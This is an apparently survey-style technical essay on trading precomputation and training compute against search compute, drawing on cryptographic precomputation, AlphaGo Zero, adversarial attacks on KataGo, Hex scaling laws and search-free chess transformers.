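The preparation takes as much work as about 500,000 individual logarithms at 512 bits and more than 500 million at 1,024 bits. The 1,024-bit figures are uncertain because they rest largely on a formula for how the method scales, but Adrian and colleagues considered the computation plausible for a government. At the time, preparing for a single 1,024-bit prime would have allowed passive eavesdropping on 18% of popular secure websites. Preparing for a second prime would have exposed traffic to 66% of one common type of virtual private network.

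### The dispute over free precomputation

Cryptographers were arguing about precomputation before Logjam. Under a standard definition, a system has 2^b security if no algorithm that runs in time 2^b or less is likely to break it. This definition counts the time to run an algorithm but not the time to find it. A precomputed table can be part of an algorithm, so a fast attack can exist under the definition even if nobody could ever compute its table.

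In 2012 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes announced a "fundamental flaw" in Mihir Bellare's security proof for HMAC, a widely used method of authenticating messages. The proof showed that if there is a fast attack on HMAC, there is also a fast attack on one of its components. They objected that it gave no fast way to find the second attack from the first. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collects the reactions. Bellare objected strongly to the word "flaw", and Yehuda Lindell replied that the proof contained no error because it used the non-uniform model.

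In the non-uniform model from complexity theory, an algorithm can receive an advice string along with its input. The advice can depend only on the input's length, so all inputs of the same length share one string. The class P/poly contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. The model limits the length of the advice but not the work needed to produce it. Aaronson, in *NSA in P/poly*, likened the Logjam database to an advice string because it is hard to compute but then helps with an enormous number of inputs. The comparison is loose, since both the size of the database and the remaining work grow faster than any polynomial.

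Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, calculated how far free precomputation distorts the standard measure of security. One example was NIST P-256, a system based on discrete logarithms in a group of about 2^256 elements. The usual attack takes about 2^128 steps. With a precomputed database of about 2^85 endpoints from chains similar to Hellman's, an attacker could succeed in about 2^86 steps. By the standard definition, P-256 therefore has far less than 2^128 security. But building the database would take about 2^170 steps, some four trillion times as many as the usual attack. Bernstein and Lange stressed that their attacks posed no risk to users.

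They also found gaps for other systems, but the sizes differed. Leaving out precomputation divided the exponent in the amount of computation an attack needs by 1.5 for elliptic curves such as P-256, and by only 1.16 for RSA. No single correction factor would therefore fix the measure, and the same problem could arise in measuring an agent's effort.

Bernstein and Lange considered several ways to change the definition and advised against two of them. One was to count logic gates instead of program steps, but the attack on P-256 still needed about as little computation as before. The other was to require uniformity, meaning one algorithm that works for a whole family of systems of increasing size. This would exclude the tables, but such a definition can't measure the strength of a particular cipher with a fixed key length.

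They recommended measuring an attack by the area of the chip multiplied by the time it runs. A large table then adds to the total throughout the attack, because the chip has to hold it. On this measure the P-256 attack comes to about 2^171 in its original form. Running many chains in parallel reduces that to about 2^128, which is no better than an attack without preparation. They also recommended adding constructivity to the definition, so that it takes account of whether anyone could produce the attack.

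Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2017), in *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, kept preparation free and asked how much it can help. They considered generic algorithms, which work in every group and use no special features of any one of them. If such an algorithm has S bits of advice, takes time T after seeing the problem and succeeds with probability ε in a group of prime order N, then, up to a constant factor,

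S × T² ≥ ε × N

The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* also shows that without advice, T has to be around √N for a good chance of success, which is 2^128 for P-256. If the advice S and the time T are equal, both are about N^(1/3), or 2^85, so a generic attack could hardly improve on the one that Bernstein and Lange described. Halving the time takes four times as much advice.

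The bound does not apply to the number field sieve, which uses special features of arithmetic with primes. It also measures advice only by its length, so a string that took 2^170 steps to compute counts the same as one of equal length that took a few seconds.

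## AlphaGo Zero, a network trained to predict its own search

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017, stores the results of search in the weights of a neural network. Unlike a chess endgame table, which has answers only for the positions its builders covered, the network can also answer for positions that no search has examined. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program as its own teacher. The network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network learns to predict those moves.

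In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, one of which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and started it from random weights.

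### How the search uses the network

Given a position, the network outputs two things in one forward pass: a probability for each possible move, including passing, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is (1 means a certain win).

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations and visits the promising ones more often. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores three numbers. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions it led to. The search runs many simulations, each with the same steps:

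1. Start from the current position and keep choosing the move with the highest Q + U, until the path reaches a position that is new to the tree.
2. Run the network on the new position and store its move probabilities there.
3. Go back along the path, add 1 to N for each move on it, and include the new value in each average Q.

Q favors moves that have worked well so far. U is a bonus for exploring:

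U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P makes the search try the network's recommended moves first. Each time the search tries a move, the denominator shrinks that move's bonus. The square root slowly raises the bonus of moves the search passes over, so it eventually tries even unlikely ones. The constant c sets how much exploration counts relative to Q.

After the simulations, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1.

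### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing against itself, 25,000 games at a time, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For the first 30 moves of a game, it sampled moves in proportion to their visit counts (a temperature of 1) to get a variety of positions, and after that it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, so that the search could try moves the network had given low probabilities.

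For each position, the program saved the visit shares π and the final result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and the sum runs over all moves. The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third discourages large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting, and k is a small constant. The result z ties the loop to the actual rules of Go, since everything else in the loss comes from the network or from a search that relies on it.

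After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, both using search. If it won more than 55% of the games, it was used to generate self-play from then on, and its searches produced the next training targets.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the same loop and loss to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its program, AlphaZero, dropped the 55% test and continually updated a single network. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialized processors, to play games and 64 newer ones for training.

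Most of the training compute was therefore search. A rough calculation for AlphaGo Zero leads to the same conclusion. In its shorter training run, it played 4.9 million games. If a game lasted 200 moves, self-play took about 1.6 trillion forward passes. Training on 1.4 billion positions added the equivalent of only about 4 billion more, if each position took as much compute as three forward passes. By this estimate, generating the data took more than 99% of the training compute.

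### A prior that search corrects

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, but B is better. To keep the arithmetic simple, let c be 1, and let every position after A have a value of 0.1 and every position after B a value of 0.5. An untried move starts with a Q of 0, and ties go to the move with the higher probability.

The first five simulations go to A. Then A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × √5 / 6, or about 0.40, while B scores 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45. The sixth simulation therefore goes to B and reveals that B has a higher value. By the eleventh simulation, B has more visits than A.

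| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability before training | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value found by the search | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Visits after 100 simulations | 18 | 82 |
| Target for the network | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Visits in the next search, if the network has learned the target | 3 | 97 |

The second term of the loss falls from 1.36 to 0.47 as the network's probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to the target. In practice, training would move them only part of the way, because the same weights have to work for every other position. Once the network has learned the target, it chooses B in a single forward pass, whereas the original search needed 11 simulations to prefer it. The next search also uses 97 of its 100 simulations to explore what follows B, so it can look further ahead and perhaps find something new for the network to learn.

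### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same kind of loop and called it expert iteration. The search is a slow expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it. Improving the network then improves the search. They tested the method on 9-by-9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

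They first tested how well a network could imitate an ordinary tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. Training on visit shares produced a player about 50 Elo points stronger than training only on the chosen moves. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each wins. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) Both networks predicted the search's moves about equally well, but visit shares also show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can put more weight on the choices that matter.

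After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A single forward pass played as well as a search of 10,000 simulations per move. Labeling the training positions took at least 4 billion simulations, so the network would have to play about 400,000 moves to save that much compute, even ignoring the compute used to fit it.

The network also made the search stronger. Search guided by the network's probabilities won 97% of games against unguided search. Doubling the simulations in unguided search instead gave a win rate of only 56%. During the full loop, later apprentices playing without search comfortably outperformed earlier experts.

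### Search as a correction to the network

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed mathematically what the visit counts represent. The visit shares approximate the move probabilities y that maximize

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(p, y)

Here q(a) is the value the search has found for move a, and KL(p, y) measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities p. The first part rewards putting probability on good moves, and the second penalizes moving away from the network's policy. Reinforcement learning methods without tree search often improve a policy in a similar way, by maximizing estimated value minus a penalty for change. This is called regularized policy optimization.

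The weight of the penalty is

λ = c × √N / (number of moves + N)

where N is the total number of simulations. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many simulations halve the pull of the network's policy. In the example with two moves, the share of visits that go to the worse move falls from 18% after 100 simulations to about 10% after 400 and 5% after 1,600.

The search can therefore take many simulations to correct a network that gives a good move a very low probability. If that probability is 0.01 and the network's favorite move has a value of 0.5, the selection rule with c = 1 first tries the good move at about simulation 2,700. With a probability of 0.001, it takes about 250,000 simulations. Grill and colleagues pointed out that this also harms the network's training, because the visit counts can't raise the target for a move that the search never tries. AlphaGo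 Zero added noise during self-play, which helps with this.

Very short searches also make poor targets. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution of the formula. This clearly improved results with 5 simulations per move but made little difference with 50.

### The network with and without search

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The well-known comparison between the network alone and the full program comes from the longer run.

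| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Size of network | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Simulations per self-play move | 1,600 (about 0.4 seconds) | 1,600 |
| Rating of the network alone | not given | 3,055 |
| Rating with search, 5 seconds per move | not given | 5,185 |
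| Match result | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Master was the version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. The ratings of 3,055 and 5,185 come from a tournament in which the full program had 5 seconds per move on four TPUs. At the speed of the three-day run, 5 seconds would allow about 20,000 simulations, though the larger network was presumably slower. The network alone used one forward pass and played the move with the highest probability.

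Search added 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds for a gap this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Nobody could measure a rate that low directly, so the ratings depend on results against opponents of intermediate strength.

AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The ratio of these ratings, 59%, doesn't measure the share of strength stored in the weights, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. A comparison with AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, is more informative. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 while searching on 176 graphics processors. The ratings predict that AlphaGo Zero's network would win about 37% of games against it without search, so the weights alone stored enough skill to play at nearly that level.

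The other 2,130 points need search, but they also depend on training, because every probability and value in the tree comes from the network. At the start of training, when the weights were random, the same search played at random. Training also reduced the amount of search that strong play required. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used 48 TPUs and had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher and used a twelfth as many TPUs, though part of that gain came from a better network design. Finding how much search a given amount of training saves requires measuring many networks at different search budgets, as in later work on Hex, rather than comparing two ratings.

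### Planning during training and planning when acting

AlphaGo Zero used search both to produce its training data and to choose its moves in matches. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these two roles in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), using MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that is not given the rules. MuZero learns an abstract model of the environment and searches with that model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

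They trained several versions on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. The versions differed only in where they used the full search. The scores below are medians across all tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Where the system used full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
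| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| During training and when acting afterwards | 100% |

Search during training therefore helps by giving the network better targets and by leading the system into more useful situations to learn from. A network trained with both benefits kept about 90% of the full system's score after the researchers switched off the search. Unlike the Elo ratings, these scores have a meaningful zero point, so the percentage can be read as the share retained without search.

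But that share varied widely by task. Only 9-by-9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search when choosing actions. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. The 90% figure therefore can't be applied to full-size Go.

More search didn't reliably help, either. When Hamrick and colleagues used up to 625 simulations per move on the tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than the normal system's, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator gave a median gain of only about 2 points.

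More surprisingly, performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator, when breadth-first search replaced the tree search. Breadth-first search examines all moves equally instead of following the network's preferences, so it often evaluated actions that the trained policy rarely took. The stored value estimates were likely poor for those actions, because they were reliable mainly in the kinds of situation that the policy produced.

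Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different type. Searching with the exact simulator helped a little, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A Go opponent can deliberately create positions that self-play rarely produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to do this against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by a method similar to AlphaZero's, and without search its network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

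The attackers played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. During their searches, they ran KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. Training the main attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

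Extra search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The table gives the amount of search in visits, KataGo's name for simulations.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Even so, the attacker, using 600 visits, won most games against a program that needed over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

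Search can correct a mistake if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Here, the network kept evaluating the ring as safe until just before the capture, so most of the evaluations in the tree contained the same error.

Training on positions with such rings was far more effective than adding search. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, a network released in May 2023 and playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Against this one attack, a single forward pass after this training did better than 10 million visits before it. The amount of search that training can replace therefore depends heavily on which positions a test includes.

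### Three attempts at defense

The new defense worked against the original attacker but not against variations of the attack. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, though the second figure is from just 40 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had run for longer by then. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat that attacker. The third was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods.

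New attackers beat all three:

| Defended program | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, attacker trained separately | 512 visits | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 visits | 4% |
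| After nine rounds | ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level, so all the KataGo programs in the table searched far more than ordinary games require. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

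Increasing search from 512 to 4,096 visits almost eliminated the separately trained attacker's wins, but the attacker from the final round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The defenses increased the compute needed for an attack, but the final-round attacker still took only 26% as much compute to train as the program it attacked, and the separately trained one took less than 5%.

The vision transformer failed too, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge a ring. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* suggested that some of the newer attacks instead delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. That would resemble an older weakness with ladders, long chains of forced moves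 that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program trained in the same way, often mishandled them.

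## Hex, where training compute and search compute were traded at a measured rate

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training saves at equal playing strength. The experiment used AlphaZero's training loop on the board game Hex.

### Why Hex suits the experiment

Hex is played on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain of stones. A full board always contains exactly one such chain, so a game can't end in a draw.

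Hex's rules work on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder without changing anything else about it. Boards from 3×3 to 9×9 are small enough that Jones could also set the ratings relative to perfect play, which gave the Elo scale a clear reference point that the AlphaGo Zero ratings lacked.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Each snapshot is a separate player with its own amount of training compute. At decision time, the players used search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is a position the network evaluates. A player with a single node does no search and chooses its move from one forward pass.

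### The exchange rate

On every board, playing strength stayed near that of random play at low training compute, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until it leveled off at perfect play. In the rising range, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker player. Adding one row and one column to the board raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

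At that slope, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games. Jones described this as roughly two thirds and suggested a simple model that would explain it, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, like two people competing at Kinniment's slot machine. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two thirds of the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest.

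In this model, strength rises by exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same figure as a yardstick for language-model agents, because independent attempts at a task would gain that much. The slope in Hex is a little steeper, so training did somewhat better than the model predicts.

Jones then compared equally strong players that split their compute differently between training and search. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about one-fifteenth as much compute per decision, until the search was down to a single node. If every node takes the same compute, a player that needs 225 nodes would need about 15 after ten times as much training, and one after a hundred times as much.

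A few hundred forward passes can replace much of a training run, even though they use far less compute. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices over the whole distribution of positions. Amos's two formulas express the same contrast. It explains why the two budgets differ so much in scale, but it doesn't predict the rate of 15 for 10.

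### The cheapest way to make many decisions

Jones's rate also has a consequence for agents that make many decisions. The derivation below is not from Jones's paper. As in the earlier break-even formula, let T be the training compute, s the compute for one decision, and n the number of decisions. At a fixed strength,

s = K × T^(−1.18)

because 10^1.18 is about 15. K is a constant that is larger for stronger play. The total compute over the agent's lifetime is

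T + n × s

More training is worth its cost as long as it saves more decision-time compute than it uses. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

1 − 1.18 × n × K × T^(−2.18) = 0

Multiplying by T gives T = 1.18 × n × s. At the split that uses the least total compute, all the decisions together therefore use about 85% as much compute as training, regardless of playing strength or the number of decisions.

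Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves the general rule and applies it to companies that run language models. If increasing training compute by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) reduces decision-time compute by α orders of magnitude, total compute is lowest when a share α/(α + β) goes to training. Jones's rate gives 54% for training and 46% for decisions. Epoch AI notes that the two amounts would differ by more than a factor of ten only if one extra order of magnitude of training compute saved less than 0.1 or more than 10 orders of magnitude at decision time.

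Substituting the formula for s into the condition T = 1.18 × n × s shows that, as the number of decisions n increases, the best T grows as n^0.46 and the best s shrinks as n^(−0.54). The table compares two equally strong agents, in arbitrary units of compute.

| | Built for 1 million decisions | Built for 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Each decision | 850 | 71 |
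| All decisions together | 0.85 billion | 7.1 billion |
| Lifetime total | 1.85 billion | 15.4 billion |
| Lifetime total per decision | 1,850 | 154 |

The agent built for 100 times as many decisions uses about a twelfth as much compute on each one. It would therefore score as much milder on a measure of effort that counts only decision-time compute, although it plays exactly as well. Adding an equal share of the training compute to each decision doesn't remove the difference, because the total per decision also falls by a factor of 12, and only the agent's lifetime total is higher.

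Developers would have good reason to build the second agent even if nobody measured effort. Making 100 million decisions with the first agent would take about 86 billion units, more than five times as much as with the second. Epoch AI has pointed out elsewhere that this trade gives increasing returns, since doubling total compute can more than double an AI system's output. At Jones's rate, doubling lifetime compute would allow about 4.5 times as many decisions.

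A thinking penalty would also favor more training and less search. Suppose the penalty counts each unit of decision-time compute 100 times as heavily as a unit of training compute. The developers would then minimize T + 100 × n × s, which is the same problem as building an agent for 100 times as many decisions. To keep the agent's strength, they would train it 8.3 times as much and cut its search by a factor of 12. Kinniment's penalty is meant to make an agent settle for a less extreme result, but developers who can retrain the agent could instead reduce the penalty by training it more and having it search less.

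The factor of 12 doesn't depend heavily on the exact rate. If ten times as much training cut the compute needed at decision time by only a factor of 3, the second agent would use about 4 times less compute on each decision. If it cut it by a factor of 100, the second agent would use about 22 times less. For language models, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a figure close to Jones's. On one science test, about 14 times as many tokens made up for ten times less training.

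The calculation assumes that developers know in advance how many decisions the agent will make and that the trade continues over the whole range. The trade must stop at one forward pass. If every node takes the same compute, going from 512 nodes to one would cover a 100,000-fold increase in the number of decisions. After that, more decisions would give developers no reason to train further unless they could also shrink the network. A table that Epoch AI reproduces from earlier work gives a narrower range for tree search, about a factor of 40 in each budget, and the trade disappears as a player approaches perfect play. A twelvefold saving is still within the table's range.

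### Training slopes in other games

Jones's rate comes from small networks playing one simple game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Their networks were small too, with layers of 4 to 256 neurons. They trained every configuration six times and gave every player 300 simulations per move.

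Elo again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute until the players approached perfect play. The slope was almost identical in the two games, at about 220 points for each tenfold increase. A player with twice its opponent's training compute would win only about 59% of games. Neumann and Gros put Jones's slope at about 520 points per tenfold increase and couldn't explain the difference. It might come from the games or from how the networks were enlarged. Jones made larger networks deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed. They also did little tuning and warned that better training settings could change their figures.

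Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found slopes of 241 and 224 Elo points in the single-player games Starpilot and Craftax, using agents that did no search. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they ran every agent on the same set of game levels and counted each level as a win for the agent with the higher score. The similarity of these slopes to those for Connect Four and Pentago may be a coincidence, since Elo differences also depend on how much luck affects the results. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In Craftax, the best network size didn't grow steadily with compute, even though the overall trend predicted performance well.

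The exchange rate depends on both the training slope and the search slope. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of each budget, the exponent in the rate is the gain from ten times as much training divided by the gain from ten times as much search. A game where training adds only 220 points could have the same rate as Hex if search also added proportionally less.

Neumann and Gros came closest to measuring the trade in an additional test on Connect Four. They gave fully trained players equal compute per decision, so players with larger networks ran fewer simulations. Larger networks still played better up to a point, and a larger compute budget extended the improvement to larger networks. They suggested a link to Jones's result, but the test didn't measure how much training compute replaces a given amount of search.

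They also compared the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with the trend in their own games. If that trend applied to Go and chess, networks up to 100 times as large would have made better use of the same training compute. But a smaller network takes less compute at every move, which can justify training it beyond the point that would be best for strength alone.

### Diminishing returns from search in chess

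Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the effect of search over a much wider range. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess network from random weights in 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, for $43 in rental fees. Training used an estimated 100 billion search simulations. The network then played matches at five search budgets against limited versions of the chess engine Stockfish.

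| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The gain from ten times as much search fell from 469 points to 137 as the search budget grew, so the amount of search that training can replace depends on the budget. If further training made the network 137 points stronger at every budget, it would replace nine tenths of the search for a player using 100,000 searches, but only about half for one using 1,000. Part of the decline may be due to running more searches in parallel at the two largest budgets, since parallel searches choose their paths without each other's results.

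Training also had diminishing returns. Braun continued the run and expected further training to add tens of Elo points rather than hundreds. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) used a curve of several straight segments joined by smooth bends, which accurately predicted held-out results from Neumann and Gros's Connect Four experiments. An exchange rate measured on one segment may therefore be wrong on the next.

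The rate also depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic or time. Braun trained a network 13 times smaller on the data from a larger one's searches. The smaller network needed 850 searches to match the larger one's strength with 64. The two then did about the same amount of neural arithmetic, but the smaller one took more than four times as long. In the time the larger network took for 64 searches, the smaller one could complete only 186, and with those it was 166 points weaker.

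### What a single rate averages over

"Equal strength" in these experiments means equal Elo, and Elo assumes that strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. The attackers that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo break this assumption, because they beat a superhuman program but lose to amateurs. Neumann and Gros checked for a related problem, that the rise in strength with network size might come from their Connect Four players' shared habits. They rated the players only against opponents that used a perfect solver with varying amounts of randomness, and strength rose with network size almost exactly as before. This makes shared habits a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that only a specially trained attacker would find.

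Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that programs playing checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. In both games the players remove pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same positions, which appear often in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted the results of these endings better than smaller networks did, but predicted openings worse, and their errors on openings increased again late in training. Neumann and Gros think the networks were forgetting what they had learned about openings, which matter far more than endings because even an unguided search can handle most endings.

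The same work shows that training improves a network's judgment more in some positions than in others. In Connect Four, where a few positions occur very often and most are rare, the networks' errors grew steadily as positions became rarer. But the rare positions usually come late in the game, when a solver needs far less time to find the right answer. The network has probably replaced a great deal of search in common opening positions, but it may have replaced very little in rare late ones. Jones's rate is an average over such positions, so it doesn't measure how much search training replaced for any one move.

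## A chess network that learned from a search engine and plays without search

AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of a search, and it normally guides another search when it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. The chess engine Stockfish 16 produced the training labels in advance, searching for a fixed time for each one, so the amount of search behind the training data can be measured in seconds.

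### Fifteen billion labels from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million human games on Lichess, which gave them about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the percentage chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took 8,864 days (about 24 years) of total engine time.

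They then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million weights. A transformer is a network whose layers use attention, which lets each part of the input draw information from every other part. Each network took a text description of a position plus one move, and output a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance. Training shifted probability towards the range that contained Stockfish's estimate.

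To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, calculates the average winning chance from the 128 probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average. A position has about 30 legal moves, so a decision takes about 30 forward passes. In Amos's notation, the network learned to approximate the objective J. The program still compares all the legal moves at decision time, but it doesn't examine the opponent's replies.

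Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name Stockfish's best move in a single pass. Among small networks trained on equal numbers of examples, these were about 250 Elo points weaker, probably because a label that gives only the best move contains less information than a winning chance.

### How close the network came to the engine

The table compares the largest network with Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by AlphaZero's method. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, outputs move probabilities (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result (the value).

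| Player | Computation per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | one pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | one pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | one pass per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
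| Stockfish, normal search | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

The network finished 412 Elo points below Stockfish, the engine that labelled its data. With that gap, it would score about 9% of the points in a match, counting a draw as half a point. The network took 57 milliseconds per move, while Stockfish took about 1,525 because it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. Stockfish gained 224 Elo points when it could concentrate 1.5 seconds on promising moves instead.

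In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, in the grandmaster range, but only 2299 against other programs. (Ruoss and colleagues set their tournament scale so that the network's tournament rating is also 2299.) They suggest several reasons for the difference. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid defeat. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably, and in most of its losses to programs, the network lost because of a single tactical blunder.

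*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks grandmasters. Online ratings tend to be much higher than in-person ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

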